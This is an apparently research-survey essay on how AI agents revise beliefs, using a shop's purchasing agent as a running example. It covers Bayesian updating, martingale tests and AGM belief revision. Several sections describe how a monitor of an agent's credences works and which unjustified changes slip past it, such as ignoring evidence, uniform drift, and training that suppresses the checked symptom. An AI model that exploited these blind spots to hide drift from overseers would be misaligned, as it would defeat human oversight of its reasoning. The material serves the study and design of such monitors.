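Jeffrey's rule follows if the agent's credences conditional on each possibility stay fixed, a requirement known as rigidity. Leitgeb and Pettigrew show that without rigidity, Jeffrey's rule doesn't always minimize expected inaccuracy, and they propose a different rule. Rigidity seems reasonable for the shop, because confusion about a date shouldn't change what a delay would show about the supplier.

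Jeffrey's rule also takes the 70% as given, which is the greater difficulty. An agent that reads "some delays lately" in its own summary has to turn those words into a number. It could read the same words in three sessions, become 70%, then 80%, then 90% confident of a delay, and apply the rule correctly every time. Checking its updates against the rule would not reveal this entrenchment.

### Trusting a future self

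An agent that plans to conditionalize has reason to respect the opinions it will hold later, since it will then know more. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a general norm in 1984, the principle of Reflection:

old(A | new(A) = r) = r.

An agent's credence in A today, conditional on its credence in A tomorrow being r, should be r. Today's credence should therefore equal the average of the possible future credences, weighted by their probabilities (the martingale property). For the agent that conditionalizes, this average is 0.18 × 0.44 + 0.82 × 0.88 = 0.80, which matches today's credence. For the double counter, the average is 0.745, which is 0.055 too low, and this difference is the bookmaker's profit.

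Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument much like Lewis's, but most philosophers reject the principle. Christensen points out that people can foresee mental illness, the effects of a drug, or the fading of trivial memories, and that they would be foolish to adopt now the beliefs they expect to have then. An agent that knows it double-counts is in this position. Reflection requires its credence today to be 0.14 on the supposition that its credence tomorrow will be 0.14. But the agent knows it could reach 0.14 only by double-counting a single late parcel, which supports 0.44. It ought to violate Reflection, because complying would bring tomorrow's drift into its credences today.

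This threatens the betting argument for conditionalization too. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* raises the problem: if the same style of argument supports a principle with compelling counterexamples, perhaps nobody should trust it. Rescorla replies that the two arguments differ. To profit from an agent that violates Reflection, the bookmaker must offer the last bet exactly when the agent's credence reaches a certain value. A bookmaker who misreads the agent may fail to offer it, and the agent can then come out ahead. By contrast, an agent that violates conditionalization is open to a sure loss even if the bookmaker lacks infallible access to its credences. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds. Geng and colleagues found that language models' stated opinions and actions can differ, so infallible access is an especially poor assumption for them.

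Van Fraassen (1995) returned to the subject without relying on bets, and compared the critics' cases to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him. An obvious repair is to limit Reflection to changes of the right kind, and Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as one about learning, or favorable changes in general. That version is much more plausible, but it can't serve as a criterion of learning, because the agent has to know which of its future changes will be learning before it can apply the principle. The agent can still sort those changes by how they will come about. For example, the shop's agent might defer to whatever credence it will form from new entries in the delivery log, but not to one it forms by rereading old notes.

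### Forgetting

Conditionalization does not allow forgetting. An agent that has learned something with certainty gives it a credence of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. An agent that drops details when it summarizes will therefore break the rule regularly, even if it reasons well at every step.

William Talbott raised the problem for people in 1991 with a spaghetti dinner. A man who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that he did. In a year he will remember only how often he used to eat it, and his credence that he had it this evening will fall to about that frequency. He won't have reasoned badly, and he would be wrong to lower his credence tonight just because he expects it to be lower later.

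If the summary kept by the shop's agent omits both the late parcel and the credence of 0.44, the next session will start again at 0.80. That session makes no mistake given its information, but the agent as a whole has discarded the evidence that supported 0.44. If the summary keeps the figure but omits the reason for it, the next session will usually do better to adopt 0.44 than to start again. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) treats a person's past and future selves as advisers whose opinions deserve some weight but not complete deference. How far an agent should trust its earlier figures depends on how well its summaries have preserved such figures before.

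In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described a case in which even a traveler whose memory is intact should become less certain of the past. A coin toss decides whether the traveler reaches Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. The guardians there leave a mountain traveler's memories alone but replace a sea traveler's memories with false ones of the mountains. A traveler who takes the mountain road is certain of it on the way, but on arrival their credence should drop to one half, because they would have the same memories whichever route they took. An agent is in a similar position if an automatic clean-up sometimes rewrites its notes without leaving a trace. It should have less confidence in even an accurate, untouched entry than it had when writing it. This departure from conditionalization is justified, so a monitor that treated every departure as drift would misclassify it. The agent could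 remove the doubt by consulting an unaltered copy of the old notes.

### Hypotheses the agent had not thought of

Everything so far assumes that the agent had all the relevant possibilities in mind from the start. Conditionalization redistributes credence among those possibilities but can't add new ones. It also can't raise a credence of zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero.

Suppose that after the late parcel the agent's credence that supplier A is reliable is 0.44, and the agent then realizes for the first time that it may have mistyped the address. It judges that this happens with 10% of orders and that a misaddressed parcel is always late, whoever ships it. The probability of a late parcel is now 0.19 if supplier A is reliable and 0.55 if not. Updating again from its original credence of 0.80 with these figures, the agent arrives at 0.58. Its credence has risen although no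 new parcel has arrived, and the change looks justified because the agent now understands its old evidence better.

No rule for such cases is generally accepted. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old credences should keep their ratios when new possibilities come into view. That works if the new possibility has no bearing on the old evidence. In the shop example, the rule would keep the agent at 0.44, even though the new possibility is a reason to doubt that the supplier caused the delay. Recalculating from the beginning handles the example better, but it requires the agent to say how likely it would have thought a possibility it had never considered. The agent could choose the figure that best protects its favorite assumption, such as a rate of mistyped addresses high enough to explain away any number of late parcels.

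### Coherent agents that disagree

Coherence leaves the agent's starting credence almost entirely open. An agent that began at 0.50 instead of 0.80 would fall to 0.17 after one late parcel and be just as coherent. Some Bayesians want to fix the starting point by spreading credence evenly over the possibilities. Leitgeb and Pettigrew derive that rule too, but only from an extra assumption that they admit may beg the question. The rule's result also depends on how the agent divides the possibilities. "Reliable" gets one half if the alternative is "unreliable", and one third if the alternatives are "slow" and "very slow".

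Enough evidence can often correct a bad prior. Suppose that half of supplier A's parcels arrive late, and compare an agent that began at 0.80 with one that began at 0.9999. After ten deliveries, the first has fallen to 0.02 and the second only to 0.98. The second falls to 0.27 after twenty deliveries and 0.002 after thirty.

More data doesn't help if the agents disagree about what the data would mean. Suppose two agents both start with a probability of 0.80 that the supplier is reliable. One assumes good roads and uses the same probabilities as before. The other assumes bad roads, on which a reliable supplier's parcels are late half the time and an unreliable supplier's are late 80% of the time. After both see the same ten deliveries, five on time and five late, the good-roads agent falls to 0.02 and the bad-roads agent rises to 0.97. Ten more deliveries in the same proportions push them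 further apart. Both agents have conditionalized correctly on the same complete record, but at least one of them is badly wrong about the supplier.

Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a coherent agent is certain that its credences will approach the truth, provided that unlimited data would settle the question. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two agents agree on which events have zero probability, each is certain that their forecasts will converge as they see more and more of the same evidence.

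Both results describe the long run, and neither gives a general limit on how long convergence takes. The certainty of convergence is also the agent's own, and an agent that ruled out the truth from the start will be just as certain that it is approaching the truth. The two agents with different views of the roads don't meet the Blackwell and Dubins condition, because each has ruled out a long-run rate of delay that the other considers possible. After ten deliveries, both nevertheless expect about half of future parcels to be late. They disagree about why, and the supplier's dispatch records would settle that, but further deliveries won't. The theorems also assume that evidence keeps arriving. If the good-roads agent stops ordering from supplier A, its credence will stay where it is.

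Coherence also doesn't determine whether the input was evidence. Conditionalization applies only once the agent has learned E, and the arguments for it take E as given. If the agent mistypes the street number and records "supplier A delivered late", its credence will fall from 0.80 to 0.44, exactly as it should after a real delay. It will make the same update if it accepts a rival supplier's email claiming that supplier A has fallen behind. To detect either mistake, a monitor would have to compare the record with the address label or check who sent the email.

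## Can unjustified change be detected from the sequence of beliefs alone?

Suppose a monitor sees only the purchasing agent's credence that supplier A is reliable, recorded after each session: 0.80, 0.44, 0.14, 0.35. Without the delivery log, the monitor can't tell whether any one of these changes was justified. But a Bayesian's credences follow statistical rules whatever the evidence turns out to be, and with enough changes a monitor can check whether an agent's credences follow them too. Economists devised one such test for people, and researchers have since applied it and similar tests to language models.

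### Changes that can't be predicted

The tests rest on the martingale property, which follows from conditionalization in one line. For an agent that is about to learn whether E is true, the expected future credence in A is

old(E) · old(A | E) + old(not E) · old(A | not E) = old(A and E) + old(A and not E) = old(A).

The purchasing agent's credence of 0.80 is more likely to rise than to fall after the next delivery, but a fall would be larger, so the agent's expected credence afterwards is still 0.80. If it were higher or lower, the agent would have a reason to change its credence now.

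Any pattern that lets a monitor use earlier credences to predict the average change in credence therefore counts against the agent. There are countless such patterns, and each test checks for only one or a few.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that a Bayesian's expected movement in belief equals its expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. On average, then, an agent that keeps changing its mind should be becoming more certain, and one that becomes certain should have moved a corresponding amount.

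The proof is short. For a single change from p to p′, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The expected value of p′ is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average, as is its sum over many changes. It is positive when a credence above 0.5 falls or one below 0.5 rises. Excess movement therefore means credences tend to return toward 0.5, and a shortfall means they tend to move toward certainty.

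Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. The person's credence starts at 1/4. If the first toss lands tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss lands heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4, all of which is gone after the second toss.

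The table applies the same calculation to the purchasing agent's next delivery, using its own probability of 0.18 that the parcel will be late.

| How the agent updates | Expected movement | Expected reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the delivery once | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Counts it twice; the monitor records only the final credence | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| Counts it twice; the monitor records both steps | 0.047 | 0.084 |
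| Counts it twice only if it is late; the monitor records only the final credence | 0.084 | 0.051 |

Counting every delivery twice produces only a small excess, because the agent overweights good news as well as bad and the two errors nearly cancel. An agent that double-counts only late parcels is much easier to detect.

The second and third rows describe the same agent. After a late parcel, a monitor that checks once per delivery records the credence falling from 0.80 to 0.14. A monitor that checks after every session also records an intermediate value of 0.44, after the agent has read the log but before it has read its own note. Because the second step always continues in the direction of the first, the movement measured across sessions is below the expected amount. The same habit therefore looks like overreaction when checked once per delivery and like entrenchment when checked after every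 session. For a Bayesian, the two quantities match however often the monitor checks.

### How much data the test needs

A single run of credences can be enough to reject the hypothesis that an agent is Bayesian, if the credences swing widely enough. For a Bayesian whose credence starts at 0.5, expected movement can't exceed 0.25. Since movement is never negative, it can exceed 5 at most one time in twenty, or the average would be too high. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cut-off to 2.69 by also limiting how much movement can vary, and their numerical work suggests that the true cut-off is closer to 1.31. For a credence that starts at 0.80, the formula that gave 2.69 gives a cut-off of 2.18. The shop's agent would exceed that on its fifth swing between 0.80 and 0.14.

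No such cut-off exists for too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one slightly raises a perfect Bayesian observer's credence that he will win. That credence can climb from 0.5 to 1 with almost no movement, because movement is the sum of the squared changes, and squaring small changes makes them much smaller. An agent that gradually becomes certain by rereading its own notes could produce exactly the same sequence of beliefs, so a monitor can't identify this kind of entrenchment from one run.

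With many runs, a monitor can test whether average movement differs from the average reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only if total movement is at least 3, because a long series of tiny rises like the observer's could otherwise fail the test. At 0.028 per delivery, an honest purchasing agent would need about 108 first deliveries from new suppliers to reach that total. To have an even chance of detecting double counting at a statistically significant level, a monitor that records only final credences would need about 1,800 first deliveries, based on the figures in the table, or about 100 if the agent double-counts only late parcels. A small shop will never have 1,800 new suppliers, but a company that runs thousands of copies of the agent might.

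Augenblick and Rabin analyzed 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement in the estimates exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20%. Careless reporting is unlikely to explain the excess, since the errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 for forecasts near 0.5. Forecasters whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit.

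They also tested an algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from the results of past games in similar situations. Its estimates moved about 7% too little. The algorithm failed the test even though it has no psychology, so a failure doesn't show what went wrong.

### Growing surer while reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models with a simpler statistic. They took many pairs of earlier and later credences and fitted the line

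change = M × earlier credence + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and for a Bayesian it should be zero. A positive slope means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a credence of 0.9 will on average rise by 0.08 more than a credence of 0.1.

Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, answered three kinds of question: forecasting questions from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, questions about contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and questions about whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, without receiving new evidence from outside. GPT-4o then read each transcript and assigned a probability after every step.

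With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. These figures are for a single step, so the effect can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Debate reduced the effect. In forecasting debates, 12 of 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

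The score was also somewhat related to accuracy. When models forecast using step-by-step reasoning, those with a score near zero did slightly better than they would have by always answering 50%, while those with a score around 0.04 did worse. He and colleagues couldn't show the same link for paper reviews, and they suggest this is because acceptance decisions are too noisy.

Two details make the score harder to interpret. As a check, the researchers told some models to argue only for their existing belief, which should have raised the score. It did in forecasting, but in step-by-step reasoning the only three negative scores came from models given this instruction, all on paper reviews. The researchers also asked GPT-4o for its own assessment as an independent observer after each step, so the score may partly measure how GPT-4o responds to a one-sided argument. Two human raters mostly agreed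 with GPT-4o, but they did the same task, so their agreement doesn't show whether the scores reflect the reasoning model's beliefs or the rater's.

### Noise that looks like overreaction

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in newer models that receive new data. Five models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned experiments in chemistry and biology. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of experiments, such as combinations of a solvent, a temperature and a concentration, and received the results from an existing dataset. GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to belong to the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments the model chose.

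Errors in estimates like these make an agent appear to overreact. Suppose the purchasing agent's credence stays at 0.80, but the monitor's readings vary randomly between 0.70 and 0.90. The agent will seem to change its mind constantly without learning anything, and its high readings will tend to precede falls. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², they add 2σ² to the expected movement at each step, which is 0.02 here. Errors of about 6.5 percentage points would produce as much excess movement as counting every delivery twice.

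Akke and colleagues corrected both statistics for noise in the readings. A reading that is too high adds to the change before it and subtracts from the change after it, so noise pushes successive changes in opposite directions. The researchers estimated the spurious movement from the size of this effect and subtracted it. For the slope, they used the previous reading as a stand-in for the current one, because the previous reading's error doesn't affect the next change. For a simulated Bayesian with noisy readings, the uncorrected slope was −0.035, which would suggest overreaction, and the corrected slope was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

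Even after correction, all five models overreacted on all six datasets in this part of the study. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. The models overreacted about as much when the researchers removed the chemistry from the prompt and gave the options unrelated names such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", so the overreaction doesn't seem to depend on what a model knows about the subject.

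The correction works only if the errors are independent and average out to zero. A judge that consistently overstates a model's confidence would still make a Bayesian appear to overreact, because exaggerated credences tend to come back down. Akke and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in the estimated beliefs but couldn't tell whether it came from the models or the judge. Inferring beliefs from choices can instead mistake exploration for a change of mind, as when an agent tries a new solvent every round to learn about solvents.

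The source of the noise also matters. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if a person's actual beliefs fluctuate at random, the test should detect that failing, and a correction for noise would hide it. Language models generate text with some randomness, so their beliefs may fluctuate in this way. If the shop's agent reorders stock according to whichever number it produces that day, the owner has good reason to care about the fluctuation.

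### Entrenchment and overreaction in the same agent

He and colleagues found entrenchment, while Akke and colleagues found overreaction. The noise correction can't explain the difference, because noise lowers the slope, so correcting He and colleagues' positive scores for independent errors would make them larger.

The difference in tasks is a more promising explanation, and Akke and colleagues favor it. The models in the earlier study could rely only on their own reasoning, while those in the later one received new results every round. But the studies also used different models. He and colleagues tested six systems from 2024 and early 2025, and the least prone to entrenchment was DeepSeek R1, the only one trained to reason at length. Separating the two explanations would require running the same models on both tasks, which neither study did.

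The interval between measurements may also matter. Akke and colleagues compared credences between rounds of evidence, while He and colleagues compared them between steps of one train of thought. The double-counting agent shows that one habit can look like entrenchment between steps and overreaction between rounds. A model that shifts its credence after reading a surprising result, then shifts it further in the same direction as it reasons, would fit both findings.

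Poker experiments show another way the two errors can coexist. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B what cards its opponent might hold and compared its answers with exact Bayesian calculations. The model's beliefs stayed closer to what the cards alone implied than to what the opponent's bets implied, which looks like inertia. Yet its updates were three to six times too large and had almost no relation to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06). The sequence of credences alone would not have revealed this; Ilanyan and Jain could establish it because they knew what each bet implied about the opponent's cards.

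Either result could also come from a model's starting beliefs rather than from how it revised them. The martingale property describes what an agent expects under its own probabilities, but a monitor observes what actually happens. Suppose the purchasing agent gives each new supplier a 0.80 chance of being reliable, and all of them are unreliable. Half of their first parcels arrive late, and the agent updates correctly on each one. Its average credence falls to 0.66, movement averages 0.066, and uncertainty rises by 0.017 instead of falling. The monitor would see a large excess of movement and conclude that the agent overreacts, although the agent's only mistake was its starting credence.

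Starting credences that are too cautious have the opposite effect. If 90% of the suppliers an agent rates at 0.60 turn out to be reliable, correct updates will mostly push its credence up, and the agent will look entrenched. So the models may partly have been correcting their first guesses, which were overconfident in the biochemistry experiments and overly cautious in the reasoning experiments. Small errors in the starting credence matter less. In simulations by Augenblick and Rabin, agents that started at 0.60 when 0.50 was correct failed the movement test in only 6% of trials with 100 runs each, barely more than the 5% expected by chance.

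### Models that read their own answers

An agent's credence shouldn't change on average when it rereads its own notes. Researchers can test for this without a judge by having a model produce its own "evidence" and then examining its predictions.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models such as GPT-3.5 a series of simulated coin flips to continue. Flips that a model generates itself add no information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its forecast. After 50 flips from the simulated coin, most models stayed close to the Bayesian standard when they generated 25 more, but departed from it more often when they generated 100. Falck and colleagues call this failure "introspective hallucination" because the model changes its predictions merely by querying itself.

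*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same question repeatedly with all the earlier answers in view. Because each answer was a single letter, they could read the exact probability of each option from the model. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few of its independently given answers before the series began reduced the drift, as did further training that pushed its early probabilities toward its later ones.

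Encouragingly, this suggests that rereading one's own conclusions need not push a belief further and further, but the belief can still settle on a less accurate answer. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 78% correctly when asked once. When it answered repeatedly in long runs, with no independent answers to start from, the averages of its answers were right only 50% of the time. Some of the loss may come from the unusual instruction to keep answering. Starting with five independent answers returned accuracy to 78%. Reducing drift didn't always make confidence better calibrated. On the same questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.13 without the initial answers to 0.20 with five.

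Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. They also warn that their training method stabilizes a belief whether or not it is true. A good monitoring result is therefore weaker evidence when the agent was trained this way, because the training directly targets the symptom that the monitor checks for.

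### Unjustified changes that pass

An agent that never changes its mind passes every test described here. If the purchasing agent ignores all deliveries and stays at 0.80, its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero, and its next change is unrelated to its current credence. Augenblick and Rabin note that from the credences alone, ignoring evidence looks the same as never having received it. Adding the truth to the end of each run, once it is known, doesn't necessarily help, because the agent still passes if 80% of its suppliers prove reliable.

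Steady drift in one direction can also go undetected. If the agent follows many suppliers, half at a credence of 0.30 and half at 0.70, it could raise every credence by 0.05 without any evidence. In the movement test, the rises from 0.30 count as excess movement and those from 0.70 as a shortfall, so the two cancel. The Martingale Score is also zero, because a uniform rise changes only the constant of the fitted line. The movement test also cannot detect any change that starts from exactly 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a set of beliefs that all go from 1/2 to 3/4, which violates the martingale property but passes their test.

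A more direct test, of whether the average change is zero, would catch both of these cases. In the simulations, it detected a wrong starting credence in 52% of trials with 100 runs, but it almost never detected mild overreaction, which the movement test found 62% of the time. A monitor would do best to use several tests and allow for the false alarms this can produce. It should also expect some justified changes to fail, such as the agent's revision when it first realizes that it may have mistyped an address.

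Even combined, such tests cannot detect when an agent updates correctly on the wrong input. If the purchasing agent opens supplier C's delivery log by mistake and uses it to update its credence in supplier A, the credence will rise and fall just as a Bayesian's should.

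## What does the logic of belief revision add?

The logic of belief revision applies directly to sentences like those in an agent's notes. It concerns what an agent must give up when it accepts a claim that contradicts its beliefs, and what else it must give up when it withdraws a belief. If these questions have firm answers, a monitor could identify some changes as errors without estimating any credences.

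The theory took its standard form in a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and is called AGM after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change, so a rule such as "orders under $500 need no approval" is close to the theory's original subject.

### Adding, withdrawing and revising

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set K of sentences that contains all of its own logical consequences. In symbols, K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of logical consequences of X. No real agent works out every consequence of what it believes, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as what the agent is committed to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains.

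Expansion, written K + p, adds p and removes nothing, so K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows, and adds nothing. Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The shop's agent accepts "supplier A takes five days" by first withdrawing whatever implies that this is false, including "supplier A takes three days", and then adding the new claim. AGM's basic postulates are the conditions a rational revision must satisfy.

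| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The agent accepts the new claim. |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only what follows from the new claim and its old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p | If the new claim fits the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all. |
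| Consistency | K \* p is consistent if p is | The agent never ends up contradicting itself unless the new claim does. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K \* p = K \* q | The wording of the claim makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates together require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q doesn't contradict the outcome of the first step.

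Inclusion catches some of the drift in the shop's notes. When a session reads "allow five days for supplier A" and writes "use supplier B for anything urgent", it adds a claim about supplier B that doesn't follow from anything it had. But Inclusion also rules out seeing ten parcels take five days and concluding that supplier A generally takes five days, since no number of parcels entails a general claim. AGM can allow that inference only if the agent already believed that such a run of deliveries would mean a slower supplier, or if the general claim arrives as the input. AGM therefore presupposes the step from parcels to generalization, which is the step a monitor most needs to judge.

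The postulates are also weaker than they look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they permit an agent to discard all its old beliefs whenever a new claim contradicts them, and keep only the new claim. For example, an agent that found one wrong price in its file could delete everything except the correction and still satisfy the postulates.

### Deciding what to give up

Suppose the agent believes that supplier A ships promptly, that promptly shipped parcels with the right address arrive within three days, and that it wrote the right address on a parcel. The parcel then takes five days. To stay consistent, the agent must give up at least one of these beliefs, but logic doesn't determine which. In AGM, the choice depends on an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to abandon them. The notation p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched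 as p, and "entrenched" is not a criticism here.

Gärdenfors proposed several conditions on the ordering, including transitivity. If p entails q, then p ≤ q, because an agent can't give up q and keep p. A conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part, since giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of p and q. Claims the agent doesn't believe rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest. The ordering then determines every contraction, because when the agent withdraws p, and p isn't a logical truth, it keeps a belief q exactly if p < (p or q).

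None of this determines how an agent should rank its beliefs. Gärdenfors suggested ranking laws of nature above single observations because they explain more. But an agent could also rank "supplier A ships promptly" near the top, blame every delay on its own addressing errors, and still satisfy all the conditions. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, note that the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain such rankings from users, data or experts. Exact revision is also co-NP-complete in general, so every known method can become impractically slow on a large store of beliefs. A language model that edits its notes has no explicit ranking, so it may keep an assumption in one session and drop it in the next.

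### When the reason for a rule disappears

The shop sells about 1.5 units of a product a day. With three-day deliveries, the agent expects to sell 4.5 units while it waits, so it records the rule "reorder at five units". Later it withdraws the assumption that delivery takes three days. AGM's postulates allow it to keep or drop the reorder rule, depending on the entrenchment ordering.

Belief bases, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson did much to develop, give a more definite answer. A base contains only the sentences an agent holds in their own right, without everything that follows from them. Compare two files:

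- "Delivery takes three days. Reorder at five units."
- "Delivery takes three days. If delivery takes three days, reorder at five units."

The two files have the same logical consequences, so they correspond to a single belief set. But if the agent deletes the opening sentence, the reorder rule remains in the file that states it as a bare rule and loses its support in the other. An agent's file of notes is a belief base, and many real notes, like the file with the bare rule, record a conclusion without the step that led to it.

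The computer scientist Jon Doyle built a program in 1979 that stored that step. His truth maintenance system recorded a justification for each belief it derived. When a belief's justification failed and no other held, the system withdrew the belief and checked everything that depended on it. It would withdraw "reorder at five units" along with "three days", unless the owner had separately asked for that level. Withdrawing the rule leaves it unsupported rather than false, so the agent has to work out the number again. For five-day deliveries it gets 7.5, which rounds up to eight units. Fan and colleagues' models often skipped this recalculation.

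Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) against holding people to such a standard. People rarely remember what first convinced them of something, and keeping track of every reason would clutter a mind with limited room. If they had to abandon every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have few left. Harman thought people should give up a belief when they come to think their reasons for it were bad, but needn't do so merely because they can't recall those reasons. On his view, an agent that finds "reorder at five units" with no explanation may keep using it.

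Harman's defence suits people better than agents. A sentence stating the reason for a rule takes little space, and an agent can keep it in a file that it opens only when revising the rule. Harman's advice also fails once the link between a rule and its reason is lost, because an agent that doesn't know the rule depended on three-day deliveries can't recognize that the reason no longer holds. Still, an agent that deleted every unexplained note would lose a lot of useful information. It would do better to keep these notes and check each one when something related changes.

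### Restoring too much

AGM has separate postulates for contraction, and philosophers have argued most about Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Under recovery, an agent that withdraws p and then accepts it again gets back every belief it lost. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it. In the standard counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she had a child. Recovery would make the reader believe again in both the son and the daughter, even though the novel is the only source for either.

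The purchasing agent could make the same mistake after believing a forged email that lists a northern and a southern warehouse for supplier A. It drops both claims, then learns from a better source that supplier A has a warehouse somewhere. Its old belief set contained "if supplier A has any warehouse, it has a northern one", which followed trivially from the belief in the northern warehouse, and a matching conditional for the southern one. Contraction under Recovery retains these conditionals, so the new information restores both locations. A belief base containing only the two warehouse claims has no such conditionals, so neither location returns. An agent that obeyed Recovery could therefore drift by reviving claims from a source it had rejected.

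### A sequence of revisions

AGM's postulates govern one revision at a time. They determine what an agent may believe after accepting p, but say almost nothing about how it must then rank its beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks that supplier B could take over if supplier A failed. It learns that supplier A has changed the color of its boxes. AGM requires it to keep its existing beliefs and add this one. But the agent could reshuffle its ranking at the same time, so that if supplier A later fails, it concludes that nobody can take over. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, found AGM too weak to protect such conditional beliefs and added four postulates:

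- If q entails p, then (K \* p) \* q = K \* q. A more specific report makes the earlier, vaguer one redundant.
- If q entails ¬p, then (K \* p) \* q = K \* q. A report that contradicts an earlier one cancels it completely.
- If K \* q entails p, then so does (K \* p) \* q. If the agent would believe p after learning q, learning p beforehand doesn't change that.
- If K \* q doesn't entail ¬p, then neither does (K \* p) \* q. If learning q wouldn't make the agent reject p, it still won't after the agent has learned p.

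To picture these postulates, suppose the agent ranks possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, by plausibility. Revising by p may move the worlds where p is true relative to the others, but it must preserve the order within each group. If the agent expected supplier B to take over regardless of the boxes' color, learning the color can't change that expectation.

One objection to the postulate on contradictory reports is that whether an agent keeps a justified belief can depend on how it divided a message into claims. Suppose supplier A writes that it has moved its warehouse and changed its carrier, and the agent records this as a single claim. If the agent later learns that the carrier has not changed, this contradicts the claim as a whole. The agent must then believe exactly what it would have believed had the message never arrived, so it loses its belief in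 the move. If it had recorded the move and the new carrier as separate claims, it would have kept that belief.

### Do smaller changes mean better learning?

AGM is often associated with minimal change, the idea that an agent should change its beliefs no more than new information requires. A monitor might therefore classify small changes as learning and large ones as drift. In *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019) asked whether the most conservative revision method leads an agent to the truth.

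In this model, an agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility, believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones, and receives an endless stream of observations. It learns the truth if it settles permanently on the actual world after finitely many observations, whether or not it knows it has done so. A problem is learnable if some method succeeds whichever world is actual and in whatever order the observations arrive.

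Three methods of belief revision respond differently to a new observation. Conditioning deletes every possible world in which the observation is false. Lexicographic revision deletes no worlds, but ranks all the worlds where the observation is true as more plausible than all the others. Minimal revision moves only the most plausible worlds where the observation is true to the top of the ranking and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

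Suppose supplier A ships only from its northern warehouse, only from its southern one, or from both, and the agent ranks these possibilities in that order. The agent can observe which warehouse a parcel came from, but never that a warehouse is unused. The table adapts their counterexample to this case and shows the rankings after each parcel, most plausible first.

| Method | After a northern parcel | After a southern parcel |
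|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | north only, both | both |
| Lexicographic revision | north only, both, south only | both, south only, north only |
| Minimal revision | north only, south only, both | south only, north only, both |

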